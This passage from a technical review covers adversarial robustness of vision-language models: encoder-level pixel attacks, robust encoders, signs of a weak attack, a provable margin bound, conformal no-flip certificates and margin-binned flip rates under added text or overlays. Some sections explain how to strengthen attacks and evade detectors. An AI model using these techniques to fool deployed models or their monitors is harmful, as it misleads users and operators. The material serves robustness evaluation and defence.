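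### Attacks through the vision encoder

Computing gradients through a whole VLM takes a lot of memory. Using the vision encoder alone takes less, and the attack then pushes the encoder's output vectors for the image as far as possible from their original values. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, tested this attack on four open models whose encoders contained between 1.6% and 18% of all the parameters. They ran 50 steps per image and asked each model for a one-sentence description. They then used another language model to judge whether the description still matched the original one.

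At a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the attack changed the description for 93.0% to 99.8% of images, depending on the model. A targeted version pulled the vectors towards those of a second, randomly chosen image. It made Phi-3.5-Vision describe the second image in only 2.0% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-3B in 9.2%, FastVLM in 26.4% and Granite-Vision in 41.2%. Changing a model's description was therefore much easier than making it describe a particular image.

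These rates don't measure how often answers flip, because a description can change from "a brown dog on a lawn" to "a fox in a field" while the answer to "Is there an animal?" remains "yes". The attack also doesn't use the question, so it may use much of its perturbation budget on parts of the picture that don't affect the answer. An attack on the margin itself should usually find flips closer to the original image, so evaluators should use one to estimate input distance where memory allows.

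Encoder attacks can also be used when a model's gradients are unavailable, on the assumption that the perturbation will transfer. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) treats a perturbation that works on one encoder as likely to work on other VLMs, but notes that researchers have explored this less for models with different architectures. A flip in a closed model is real wherever the perturbation came from, but the absence of a flip is only weak evidence of robustness, since the perturbation may not have transferred.

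### Robust encoders

Adversarial fine-tuning trains an encoder on attacked images. FARE, a widely used method, trains the encoder to produce nearly the same vectors for an attacked image as the original encoder produces for the clean one. Developers can then put the new encoder into an existing VLM. This is meant to make the margin fall more slowly as pixels change, which would increase the input distance even if the margin on the clean image stays the same.

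Wang, Zhang and colleagues put several such encoders into LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured its average accuracy on four visual question-answering benchmarks. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, accuracy fell from 55.3% on clean images to 2.5% under an attack at 2/255. With FARE, it fell from 48.1% to 29.0%. With their own method, which also uses image captions during training, it fell from 47.5% to 30.1%. Compared with the ordinary encoder, both methods lowered accuracy on clean images by 7 to 8 points and raised it under attack by about 27 points.

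*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested LLaVA at the larger budget of 8/255, with a single attack and then a stronger sequence of attacks. The table gives average accuracy on the same four benchmarks.

| Vision encoder | Clean images | Single attack | Attack sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 54.5% | 12.5% | 0% |
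| FARE | 48.5% | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 46.4% | 21.8% | 13.1% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 51.9% | 32.5% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, with the VLM also trained on attacked images | 49.4% | 34.0% | 30.2% |

AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on web-scale data of attacked images and their captions, with no requirement that its vectors stay close to those of the original CLIP. It outperformed FARE on both clean and attacked images. The additional training in the last row changed the language model and the projector but not the encoder. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the same training reduced clean accuracy to 36.5% and left accuracy under the attack sequence at zero.

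Malik and colleagues conclude that the combination of images and text in the encoder's training was critical. They mainly compare this encoder with a smaller one trained only on labelled images and on far less data, so the experiment does not separate the effect of text from that of scale. Even the best model in the table lost nearly two fifths of its accuracy under the attack sequence.

Resistance to pixel attacks doesn't necessarily extend to other changes. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compares robust and ordinary CLIP models on difficult natural variations, without optimised noise, and reports that the robust models did worse in most cases. An evaluator who chooses a robust encoder should therefore repeat the blur, rotation and overlay tests on it.

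### When a weak attack makes a model look robust

Results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the ordinary CLIP encoder show how much the strength of the search matters. All four rows of the table use VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs.

| Study | Attack | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Luo and colleagues | PGD, 50 steps, one start | 8/255 | 100% | 57.6% |
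| Malik and colleagues | Self-adjusting PGD, 100 steps | 8/255 | 75.5% | 26.3% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Two rounds of self-adjusting PGD | 2/255 | 76.7% | 7.7% |
| Malik and colleagues | Attack sequence | 8/255 | 75.5% | 0% |

The model kept more than half of its correct answers in the first row and almost none in the third, where the budget was only a quarter as large. Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions. Wang, Luo and colleagues kept only questions that all five of their models answered correctly, which probably removed many that were easy to flip. But the two rows from Malik and colleagues use the same model, benchmark and budget, and accuracy still fell from 26.3% to zero with the stronger attack.

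The choice of target answers may explain some of this. The single attack lowered the likelihood of one accepted answer, while the sequence used several. If people had answered both "sofa" and "couch", a model attacked only on "sofa" could still answer "couch" and be marked correct. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the evaluator knows every option.

Too few steps can also hide a flip. With a step of 1/255, a pixel value needs eight steps to reach the edge of an 8/255 budget, and more if the gradient changes direction. Even a long search may settle at an image where no small step lowers the margin, although another image within the budget would flip the answer. Restarts address this by repeating the search from different random points near the clean image. The evaluator counts the answer as vulnerable if any run flips it, and should report the number of restarts.

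Blocked gradients are harder to notice. Suppose an attacker raises the usual training loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer, on a question with two options. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of the margin $m$ multiplied by $-1/(1+e^m)$. At a margin of 20, the multiplier's magnitude is about two billionths, which 16-bit half precision rounds to zero, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. Lowering the margin itself avoids this multiplier. Malik and colleagues ran their first attacks in half precision and repeated the unsuccessful ones in single precision, which may have fixed some failures of this kind.

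A defence can also block gradients. If a system rounds every pixel value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the model, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding were absent, use it to alter the image, and then test the altered image on the full system.

Random noise makes the gradient unreliable rather than zero. Malik and colleagues added noise to each image before the ordinary CLIP-based model saw it, and accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of robust models. The benefit remained when the attack averaged the loss over many noisy copies of the image, but not when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, so they recommend the noise only against attackers who don't know how the system processes images.

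Several checks can expose a weak attack. Adding steps and restarts should soon stop producing new flips, and a very large budget should flip almost every answer. The success rate should also never fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The targeted attack by Zini and colleagues on Phi-3.5-Vision fails this last check, with a success rate of 2.0% at a budget of 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.20. The drop could be chance, but quadrupling the budget should have raised the success rate if the smaller budget had been the obstacle. Zini and colleagues call the model highly robust, yet their untargeted attack changed its descriptions of 93% of images at the smaller budget. A poor search is at least as likely as robustness to explain the low targeted rate, and running more steps with a different step size would be an easy test.

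## How large a shift must be to flip an answer

No perturbation can flip an answer if it moves the scores too little to close the margin. Calculating this can therefore rule out a flip, which a failed attack can't do. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) prove an exact limit of this kind for image classifiers and use it to certify answers as stable. They also test whether perturbing an image provides any information beyond its clean scores.

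### The inequality and its proof

Let $s(o)$ be the clean score of option $o$ and $s'(o)$ its score after the perturbation. The score shift has one entry per option, $\Delta_o = s'(o) - s(o)$, and its length is

$$\|\Delta\| = \sqrt{\sum_o \Delta_o^2}$$

Let $m$ be the clean margin of the predicted option over the runner-up. If the answer flips, then

$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

To prove this, call the clean answer $a$ and the new answer $b$.

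1. After the flip, $b$ scores at least as high as $a$, so $s'(b) \ge s'(a)$.
2. Writing each perturbed score as the clean score plus its shift gives $s(b) + \Delta_b \ge s(a) + \Delta_a$, which rearranges to $s(a) - s(b) \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a$.
3. The runner-up is the closest competitor on the clean input, so $a$ led $b$ by at least $m$. Therefore $m \le \Delta_b - \Delta_a$.
4. A difference between two numbers is never more than the sum of their sizes, so $m \le |\Delta_a| + |\Delta_b|$.
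5. For any two numbers, $(u+v)^2 = 2(u^2+v^2) - (u-v)^2$, which is at most $2(u^2+v^2)$. Taking $u = |\Delta_a|$ and $v = |\Delta_b|$ gives $m \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{\Delta_a^2 + \Delta_b^2}$.
6. The full length also includes the squared shifts of the other options, which can only make it longer. So $m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$.

A cruder argument bounds $|\Delta_a|$ and $|\Delta_b|$ separately by the full length, which gives a constant of 2. Step 5 improves on this by using the fact that they can't both equal the full length.

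The constant $\sqrt{2}$ cannot be made smaller. Suppose $a$ loses $t$, $b$ gains $t$ and nothing else moves. The shift has length $\sqrt{2}\,t$, so the bound is $2t$, which is exactly how much the gap closes. An answer with a clean margin of $2t$ therefore ends in a tie, which Kalita and Singh count as a flip. With a constant of 1.4, the rule would wrongly classify this answer as safe.

### What the bound allows and what it rules out

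In the four-option example, A led B by 1.5. Suppose a perturbation lowers A from 4.0 to 3.2, raises B from 2.5 to 3.4 and leaves C and D unchanged. The shift is (−0.8, 0.9, 0, 0), its length is about 1.20, and the bound is about 1.70. The clean margin is below the bound, so a flip is possible. In this case the answer does flip, because the margin of A over B falls to −0.2. If A had started 3.0 ahead, the same shift would have left it 1.3 ahead.

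A margin below the bound is necessary for a flip but not sufficient. Adding 5 to all four scores gives a shift of length 10 and a bound of 14.1, but A still leads B by 1.5. A shift that raises A by 0.9 and lowers B by 0.8 is as long as the one in the example, but it widens the margin.

Subtracting the average shift from every entry removes movement that all the options share. The proof still works because step 3 uses only the difference between two shifts. When every score rises by 5, the corrected length is zero. For single-token options, the correction also makes logits and log-probabilities give the same length. The normalising term in the log-probabilities can change between the two runs, which moves them all by the same amount and lengthens the uncorrected shift.

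An evaluator who has both the original and perturbed scores can check for a flip directly, without the length. The length is useful when the perturbed scores are unknown but there is a limit on how far they can be from the original scores.

### From score shifts to pixel changes

One such limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that the score shift is never longer than $L$ times the Euclidean length of the pixel change. Substituting it into the inequality shows that no pixel change shorter than

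$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can flip the answer. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this version. It gives a lower bound on the input distance, whereas a successful attack gives an upper bound.

It is hard to find a small enough $L$. Tsuzuku and colleagues calculate a limit for each layer and combine the limits, mostly by multiplication, so overestimates compound. In a small image classifier with ordinary training, their value of $L$ was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The distance they could guarantee was roughly 1/80 of the smallest successful change found by DeepFool. A VLM has far more layers, so the same method would probably guarantee a distance close to zero.

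Robustness is harder to guarantee at high resolution because more pixel values can change. If each of the 2.4 million values in an 896 × 896 colour image may move by up to 8/255, the total change can have a Euclidean length of about 49. To guarantee that no such change flips an answer with a margin of 1.5, $L$ would have to be below about 0.02.

### The bound for CLIP-type models

In a CLIP-type model, the image vector and the caption vectors all have length 1, which allows a simpler guarantee. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the leading caption's cosine similarity to the image exceeds every other caption's by at least $g$, the answer survives any change to the image vector of length up to $g/2$. Because each caption vector has length 1, a change of length $r$ can move each similarity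 by at most $r$. In the worst case, the leading caption's similarity falls by $r$ and a competitor's rises by $r$, so the gap shrinks by $2r$.

For a cosine margin of 0.03, the guarantee covers changes of up to 0.015, equivalent to turning the image vector by less than one degree.

That worst case requires two caption vectors that point in opposite directions, but those for "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" are far from opposite. A sharper limit divides the margin by the distance between the two caption vectors, much as Tsuzuku and colleagues do with the weights of a classifier's last layer. If the captions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, their vectors are 0.63 apart, and an answer with a margin of 0.03 cannot flip unless the image vector changes by at least 0.047, about three times the worst-case limit. With more than two captions, the limit is the smallest result of dividing the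 top caption's lead over each competitor by the distance between their vectors.

The guarantee concerns the image vector, and a small change in pixels can move that vector a long way. Liu and colleagues report that an attack at 1/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 1.2%. The attack must therefore have moved the vector by more than half the margin on almost every image that CLIP had classified correctly. The guarantee also doesn't apply to VLMs that write answers, because a language model comes between the image vectors and the scores.

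### A no-flip certificate

To apply the inequality to a new image, an evaluator would need its score shift, and measuring that shift would already show whether the answer flipped. Kalita and Singh avoid this by measuring shifts on other images in advance. Their method, a form of conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Choose a set of perturbations and collect calibration images from the same source as the images to be certified. Nobody needs to know the correct answers.
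2. Apply every perturbation to each calibration image, take the longest score shift and multiply it by $\sqrt{2}$. The result, $R$, is the largest clean margin that a shift of that length could overturn.
3. Choose a permitted failure rate $\beta$. With $n$ calibration images, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest value of $R$, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\beta) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
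4. Certify a new input if its clean margin is above the threshold.

Suppose nine calibration images have $R$ values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.6. For a permitted failure rate of 20%, $k$ is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 1.4. The four-option example has a margin of 1.5, so it would receive a certificate. The perturbation that flipped it above has an $R$ of 1.70. If the perturbation set included that perturbation, the flip would be one of the permitted failures. A permitted failure rate of 10% raises the threshold to 2.6. At 5%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine values, so the method certifies nothing. A 5% rate needs at least 19 calibration images.

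The probability that an input is both certified and flipped is at most $\beta$. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its $R$ is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. A certified answer can flip only if this $R$ exceeds the eighth-smallest calibration value. That requires it to be in one of the top two places, so the probability is at most 20%.

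Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with convolutional networks and vision transformers on four image sets. They used six mild perturbations: a 2-degree rotation, slight changes in brightness and contrast, weak noise, light blur and JPEG compression. Each run had 1,000 calibration images.

| Permitted failure rate | Inputs certified | Certified and flipped, average | Certified and flipped, worst run |
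|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | below 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

No run violated the guarantee, but this is a weak test because the guarantee applies to the failure rate among all inputs, not just certified ones. At a permitted rate of 5%, only 1.2% of the convolutional networks' CIFAR-10 images were certified, so the rate would have stayed within the limit even if all of those answers had flipped. A better test is how often $R$ itself exceeded the threshold. This happened significantly more often than permitted in 6 of the 84 runs, and chance alone would produce about 4, so the calibration seems sound.

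The low failure rates also show how cautious the certificate is, since many long shifts raise the threshold without flipping an answer. The evaluator could instead calibrate on the largest amount by which any competitor gained on the predicted option, the quantity in step 3 of the proof. This is never larger than $R$, and the same ranking argument applies, so it would certify at least as many inputs with the same guarantee.

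The guarantee applies only to the perturbations used in calibration. If the threshold was calibrated on light blur and 2-degree rotations, the guarantee does not cover a text overlay, which may shift the scores much further. The guarantee also depends on new images resembling the calibration images. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, a threshold calibrated on clean images certified less than 1% of inputs. None of the certified inputs flipped, but the method did not guarantee this.

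The ranking argument fails against an adaptive attacker, who searches for a change that shifts the scores more than the calibration perturbations did. The attacker may also alter the image before the system receives it. If the attack gives a wrong answer a large margin, the system will certify that answer. The certificate would be correct in a narrow sense, since mild blur might not flip the wrong answer.

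### Whether perturbing adds to the clean score

If the margin is enough to tell which answers are likely to flip, running the perturbations on every input may waste compute. Kalita and Singh tested this by comparing the clean image's top probability alone with a consistency score. The score is the average of two quantities: the share of the six perturbations that leave the answer unchanged, and 1 minus the average change in the top probability.

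They measured performance by AUROC, which for error detection is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance. In the attack rows of the table, clean images should score higher than attacked ones.

| Task | Top probability | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on clean images, frozen convolutional networks | 0.876 | 0.819 |
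| Errors on clean images, frozen transformers | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Errors on clean images, networks trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Attacked images at 2/255 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| Attacked images at 4/255 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Attacked images at 8/255 | 0.02 | 0.73 |

On clean images, the consistency score did worse in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, in which the researchers trained only a new final layer, the deficit was 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073), and the score took 8 to 15 times as long to compute.

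The inequality suggests why, since whether an answer flips depends on the clean scores, which the evaluator already has, and on the shift. Perturbing can therefore help to detect errors only if wrong answers shift differently from correct ones among images with the same clean scores. To check, Kalita and Singh sorted the images in each run into ten groups by margin and compared the shifts within each group. Shift length separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than chance.

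For the networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging the outputs of extra runs improved the confidence estimate, but counting disagreements did not. Averaging the predicted probabilities over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of the image gave an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the clean image alone.

Perturbing did help when added noise had corrupted the clean scores. On those images, the consistency score was better than the margin at detecting errors by 0.05 to 0.11. Blur was the most useful perturbation, probably because it removes some of the noise, so an answer that changes after blurring likely depended on the noise. But on images that were already blurred, the consistency score was about 0.04 worse than the margin. An operator would need to know what was wrong with an image before deciding which score to trust.

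An AUROC below 0.5 means that attacked images usually had higher top probabilities than clean ones. Reversing the rule, so that unusually high confidence is treated as suspicious, would give AUROCs of about 0.63, 0.90 and 0.98 at the three budgets, which beats the consistency score at the two larger ones. But an attacker could easily evade the reversed rule by stopping as soon as the answer flips instead of pushing the confidence higher.

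Attackers can evade the consistency score too. Kalita and Singh modified the attack to favour wrong answers that stay stable under the six perturbations. With a strong preference for stability at 4/255, the AUROC fell to 0.09, but only 6% of the attacks changed the answer. They conclude that an attacker can rarely fool the model and the detector together. Their intermediate setting is less reassuring, because at 8/255, 86% of the attacks changed the answer and the AUROC was only 0.67.

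### What carries over to option scores

The inequality is arithmetic, so it holds for a VLM's option scores as well as a classifier's. The scores can be logits for letters, log-likelihoods of full answers or averages over rotations, as long as both runs use the same method and the answer is always the highest-scoring option. The inequality does not cover answers that a model samples or reaches through written reasoning, because these can change even if the measured scores barely move.

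The certificate applies to VLMs under the same conditions, and the perturbations can include text overlays or irrelevant captions. Calibrating each type of perturbation separately would keep a strong one from raising the threshold for the others. If several questions share an image, the calibration set should contain only one of them, since their shifts are not independent. The share of a VLM's answers that could be certified is unknown. In Kalita and Singh's results at a permitted rate of 5%, the certified share ranges from 1.2% of images for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 to 63.5% for transformers on STL-10, an easier dataset.

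Whether perturbation adds information beyond a VLM's clean scores has to be tested empirically. Rosenfeld and colleagues found higher accuracy on questions with stable answers, but those questions may have had larger margins. The direct test is to compare correct and wrong answers with similar margins, as Kalita and Singh did.

*HalluPrism* (Prakash, Dasgupta and Chakraborty, 2026) comes closest to such a comparison. It tested four open VLMs on four benchmarks, using three formulas that lower a model's confidence according to its response to perturbations. The best formula for each model ranked correct above wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for clean confidence alone. This agrees with the classifier result but supports it only weakly, because the formulas mixed image changes with altered prompts and a blank-image test. The blank-image score was near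 its maximum for almost every question, so it may have obscured the effect of the other measurements. The same measurements did help predict what kind of error a model had made.

For closed models, the alternative to perturbing an image is often to ask the same question again. In *Mutual Colormap Dependence*, Vohra, Jiang and Xu (2026) compared the two methods on four frontier VLMs. They measured how much a model's answers disagreed when a biomedical image was shown in six colour schemes, and how much six answers to the plain grey image disagreed. With equal numbers of calls, recolouring was reliably better at flagging wrong answers in only one of 12 combinations of model and image set. That was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 50 medical questions, where its repeated answers disagreed on just one question and so gave almost no signal. The other 11 results don't show that the two methods are equally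 good, because four came from an exact counting task on which nearly every answer was wrong, and most of the rest had wide intervals.

VLMs also show the misleading confidence that made perturbation useful for classifiers. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that the accuracy of two small models collapsed under severe underexposure, but their token probabilities did not respond. Khanmohammadi and colleagues used attacks that preserve the answer to make four VLMs generally more confident in wrong answers than in correct ones. Dark and attacked images are therefore the most promising for testing whether shifts in a VLM's scores reveal errors that its margins miss.

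## Whether small margins predict flips in practice

An answer flips only if a perturbation shifts the scores enough to overcome the margin. How often answers with small margins flip therefore also depends on how far the perturbation moves the scores, in which direction, and how much the movement varies between questions. An evaluator can measure how often they flip by grouping questions by clean margin and counting the flips in each group.

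### Flip rate by margin bin

The evaluator records the clean margin of every item, sorts the items by margin into bins of equal size, and plots the flip rate in each bin, with one curve per perturbation. The curve falls as the margin grows if small margins predict flips, and is flat if the margin does not predict which answers will flip. The bins must not be too small, because a flip rate of 10% in a bin of 100 independent items has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

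For yes/no questions, the bins should keep the sign of the margin. Suppose 100 "yes" answers and 100 "no" answers all have margins close to zero, and a perturbation pushes every answer towards "no". It may flip all of the "yes" answers and none of the "no" answers. A bin based on absolute margin would show a 50% flip rate, and the flips would look random even though the sign predicts every outcome.

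Comparing models at equal margin shows whether one flips more often because it has more small-margin answers or because the perturbation moves its scores further. Suppose two models both flip 30% of answers with margins below 1 and 5% of the rest. If margins are below 1 for 40% of the first model's answers and 20% of the second's, the overall flip rates are 15% and 10%. The first model's rate is higher only because more of its answers have small margins. Some models give larger margins to all their answers, so the evaluator should also compare models by margin rank, for example on the tenth of each model's answers with the lowest margins.

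Wang, Yao and colleagues binned flips in this way in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B on about 30,000 yes/no questions from the POPE, AMBER, MME and GQA benchmarks. After each question they added a random encyclopedia sentence, averaging about 21 words. They excluded sentences that contained words such as "yes" or "no" and those that CLIP rated as similar to the image. They tested one version with the sentence alone and another with an introduction that called it a caption "possibly related to the image".

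The table gives flip rates with the introduction for three groups of questions, ranked by absolute clean margin. The groups appear to be thirds, because averaging their flip rates gives the overall rates. The last column, calculated on that assumption, gives the share of all flips that fell in the group with the smallest margins.

| Model | Benchmark | Smallest margins | Middle | Largest margins | Share of flips in smallest group |
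|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 42.2% | 6.4% | 0.1% | 87% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 52.4% | 31.6% | 2.6% | 61% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME | 52.1% | 33.0% | 5.3% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 56.3% | 42.3% | 9.6% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | POPE | 42.6% | 15.4% | 3.1% | 70% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER | 46.0% | 18.7% | 3.0% | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MME | 42.8% | 21.7% | 5.9% | 61% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | GQA | 53.6% | 33.0% | 5.5% | 58% |

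The flip rate falls steeply in all eight rows. However, these flips seem to be changes in the margin's sign, and the written answers changed much less often. On POPE, LLaVA's margin changed sign on 16.5% of questions, but its written answer changed on only 2.3%. On AMBER, the rates were about 29% and 5.7%.

That difference is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the sign of the margin matched the written answer on more than 90% of samples for every model and benchmark. If this held both with and without the added sentence, the two flip rates could differ by at most 20 points, but on AMBER they differ by 23. Either the match was worse in one condition or the two rates come from different set-ups. The bins are good evidence that a small clean margin predicts a later change of sign, but an evaluator who cares about what users see should also bin the flips in written answers.

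### A line that predicts the new margin

Wang, Yao and colleagues also plotted each question's margin ("yes" minus "no") with the added text against its clean margin. The points lay close to a straight line:

$$m_c \approx a\,m_0 + b$$

where $m_0$ is the clean margin and $m_c$ is the margin with the text. The slope $a$ shows how much of the original difference between questions remains, and the intercept $b$ is a push that every question receives. A negative $b$ pushes towards "no".

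The model is undecided when $m_c$ is zero. Setting $a m_0 + b = 0$ and solving for $m_0$ gives the clean margin at which this happens:

$$m_0 = -\frac{b}{a}$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is −0.6. The boundary moves from 0 to 0.75, so "yes" answers with clean margins between 0 and 0.75 become "no". A clean margin of 0.5 becomes −0.2, while a margin of 1.0 shrinks to 0.2 and the answer stays "yes". A "no" answer with a margin of −0.5 moves to −1.0, further from the boundary.

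The next table gives the fitted values for the two models. Wang, Yao and colleagues label them as results without the introduction, but they match the paper's values elsewhere for the version with the introduction. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new margins that the line accounts for.

| Model | Benchmark | $a$ | $b$ | $R^2$ | New boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | POPE | 0.55 | −1.05 | 0.90 | 1.9 |
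| LLaVA-1.5-7B | AMBER | 0.52 | −1.15 | 0.79 | 2.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | MME | 0.54 | −1.08 | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | GQA | 0.48 | −0.92 | 0.74 | 1.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | POPE | 0.56 | −1.58 | 0.86 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | AMBER | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.86 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | MME | 0.56 | −1.13 | 0.74 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | GQA | 0.62 | −1.55 | 0.78 | 2.5 |

A boundary at 1.9 is far from a tie, since with only two options that margin gives "yes" a probability of 0.87. A margin of 2.8 gives it 0.94. Based on the lines for POPE, a "yes" with a clean margin of 2.3 would keep a margin of about 0.2 in LLaVA but fall to about −0.3 in Qwen2-VL-2B, so only Qwen2-VL-2B would change its answer.

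A line fitted the InternVL3-8B results well on all four benchmarks, with $R^2$ between 0.87 and 0.96. It did not fit the Qwen2-VL-7B results well, with $R^2$ of 0.63 on AMBER, 0.51 on GQA and 0.42 on MME.

A high $R^2$ does not guarantee good predictions of flips, because $R^2$ rises when clean margins are widely spread, even if the line misplaces many questions near the boundary. Predicting flips on questions left out of the fit is a better test. Wang, Yao and colleagues ran this test for LLaVA on POPE, using the version without the introduction. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines the share of predicted flips that occurred with the share of actual flips that the line predicted. The full line scored 0.85 out of 1. Adding a constant to every margin scored 0.71, and multiplying every margin by a constant scored zero, because the multiplier was positive and couldn't change any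 margin's sign.

The predicted margins were off by 0.52 on average, which corresponds to about 0.7 in clean margin on either side of a boundary near 1.8. The line is therefore a good guide for a "yes" with a clean margin of 0.5 or 4, but not for one at 1.6.

They also tried to undo the effect by subtracting $b$ from each new margin and dividing by $a$. With values fitted on other POPE questions, this reduced LLaVA's flips from 16.6% to 6.1%. Values fitted on POPE also reduced flips on AMBER from 29.1% to 14.7%. Dividing by a positive $a$ never changes a margin's sign, so the recovered answers depend only on $b$. They show that the push towards "no" is similar across benchmarks, but not whether the slope $a$ is.

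On multiple-choice questions, the margin of the correct option over the strongest wrong one also followed a line, with $R^2$ between 0.73 and 0.94 when the passage had the introduction. The slopes were between 0.58 and 0.91, and the boundary moved by no more than about 0.3. This small shift makes sense if the added text favours particular answer words, because favouring "no" lowers the margin whenever "yes" is correct, while favouring the letter B raises the margin on some questions and lowers it on others.

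### Where the push comes from

The irrelevant passage causes less of the shift than the paper's title suggests. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested LLaVA on POPE, varying what they added and where.

| Added text | Position | $a$ | $b$ | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction and passage | After the question | 0.55 | −1.05 | 16.5% |
| Introduction only | After the question | 0.58 | −0.91 | 13.5% |
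| Introduction and passage | Before the question | 0.73 | −0.04 | 3.7% |

Introducing a caption without supplying one flipped 13.5% of answers, and adding the passage raised this by only 3 points. The passage mattered more after a more neutral introduction, raising flips from 6.7% to 14.5%. Moving all the added text in front of the question nearly eliminated the push towards "no". Much of the effect therefore seems to come from interrupting the prompt just before the answer. Choosing different random passages left $a$ and $b$ almost unchanged, which fits this explanation.

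The direction of the push also depends on the answer words. When LLaVA had to reply "True" or "False" to the POPE questions, the passage with its introduction pushed answers towards "True" ($a$ = 0.51, $b$ = 1.12). This put "False" answers with clean margins between about −2.2 and 0 at risk, and 42.6% of all answers flipped. Images with fragile "yes" answers may therefore not be fragile with other answer words.

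Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a line appears because the added tokens compete with the original ones for attention. If the image and question keep a share $\lambda$ of the attention, the new margin is roughly $\lambda$ times the old one plus $(1-\lambda)$ times the margin the added text would produce alone. Then $a$ equals $\lambda$, and longer passages should lower it by taking a larger share. But when they tested length with the passage before the question, $a$ rose slightly, from 0.70 for short passages to 0.74 for long ones. This result supports their caution in presenting the account as a motivation for the line and not as a full causal explanation.

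### Small gaps during written reasoning

Because written reasoning can diverge long before the final answer, Jung and colleagues looked at individual tokens in the outputs of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They took cases where a slight image change had flipped the answer and compared the model's top-ranked next token for each image after the same preceding text. When the tokens differed, they marked a divergence, aligned the two texts again and continued.

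The margin for each token was the probability of the most likely option minus that of the second most likely. It was below 0.3 for 93.0% of the 2,775 divergence tokens and 11.7% of the 88,071 other tokens. The median margin was smaller at divergence tokens than at other tokens in all 15 combinations of model, dataset and image change.

A small gap is a less reliable warning sign, because ordinary tokens are much more common than divergence tokens. The percentages imply that about 2,600 divergence tokens and 10,300 other tokens had small gaps, so about one small gap in five marked a divergence, compared with about one in 400 larger gaps. A small gap is therefore nearly necessary for divergence but far from sufficient. The false alarm rate may be higher in practice, since the count left out every answer that stayed the same.

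The result also follows partly from how it was measured. If a slight image change moves the token scores only a little, the preferred token can change only where the top two were already close. The 93.0% figure confirms that most of these shifts were small. It doesn't show that the gap on the clean image would have predicted which answers would flip. Testing that would require comparing whole answers, flipped and unflipped, by the number and size of the small gaps in their reasoning on the clean image.

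Jung and colleagues used the gap to decide when to intervene in the model. Their method edits the model's internal activations to restore its original answer, and they compared editing at every token with editing only after the gap had fallen below 0.3. The selective version better balanced restoring flipped answers and preserving stable ones in all six comparisons, by 1.5 to 9.0 points.

### Overlaid words and the model's first choice

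Text overlays allow a more specific test, because the evaluator knows which option the text should favor. *When Text Hijacks Vision* (Qi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents VisualTextTrap, a benchmark of 6,057 multiple-choice samples about videos. Some samples have text on every frame that contradicts the scene and supports a wrong option. On such samples from one video collection, Qwen3-VL-8B chose the option the text supported 71.1% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 7.4% of the time.

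For each contradictory sample, Qi and colleagues plotted the change in the correct option's probability against the change in the overlaid option's probability. In most cases the correct option lost probability and the overlaid one gained it. They conclude that the overlaid text has a stronger effect when the model is already uncertain about the image.

Their evidence for this conclusion is weak. They treat a model as unsure if it answered the clean video wrongly, but a model can assign a probability of 0.95 to a wrong answer. They also don't report how much more the overlaid option gained in these cases than in the others. Sorting the samples by their margin on the clean video would test the claim directly.

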